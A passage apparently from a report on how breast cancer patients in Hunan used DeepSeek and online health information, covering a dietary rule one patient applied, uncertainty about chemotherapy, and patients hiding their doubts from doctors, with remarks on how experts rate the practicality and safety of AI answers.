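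The clearest example in the Hunan interviews of a patient acting well on an answer is a small decision about food. She got advice from DeepSeek to be careful with peaches if she had mouth ulcers or diarrhoea, and she decided each day whether to eat them. The advice gave her a rule she could apply herself, which is what experts look for when they rate how practical an answer is.

Treatment decisions were much harder. One woman had read that chemotherapy would certainly break down her body, and couldn't decide whether to have it. Another found information that contradicted her doctor's plan but didn't say where her doubts came from, because she was afraid her doctor would tell her to go and ask the people online. Others were more open, including one who showed her doctor a screenshot about tablets that supposedly raise white blood cell counts and asked whether she could take them.

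The interviewers were nurses from the hospital's own breast department, so some patients may have played down how often they ignored medical advice. Even so, experts judging safety often give credit to an answer that tells the patient to talk to her doctor, and that advice does little to protect someone who is afraid to do so, like the woman who kept quiet.
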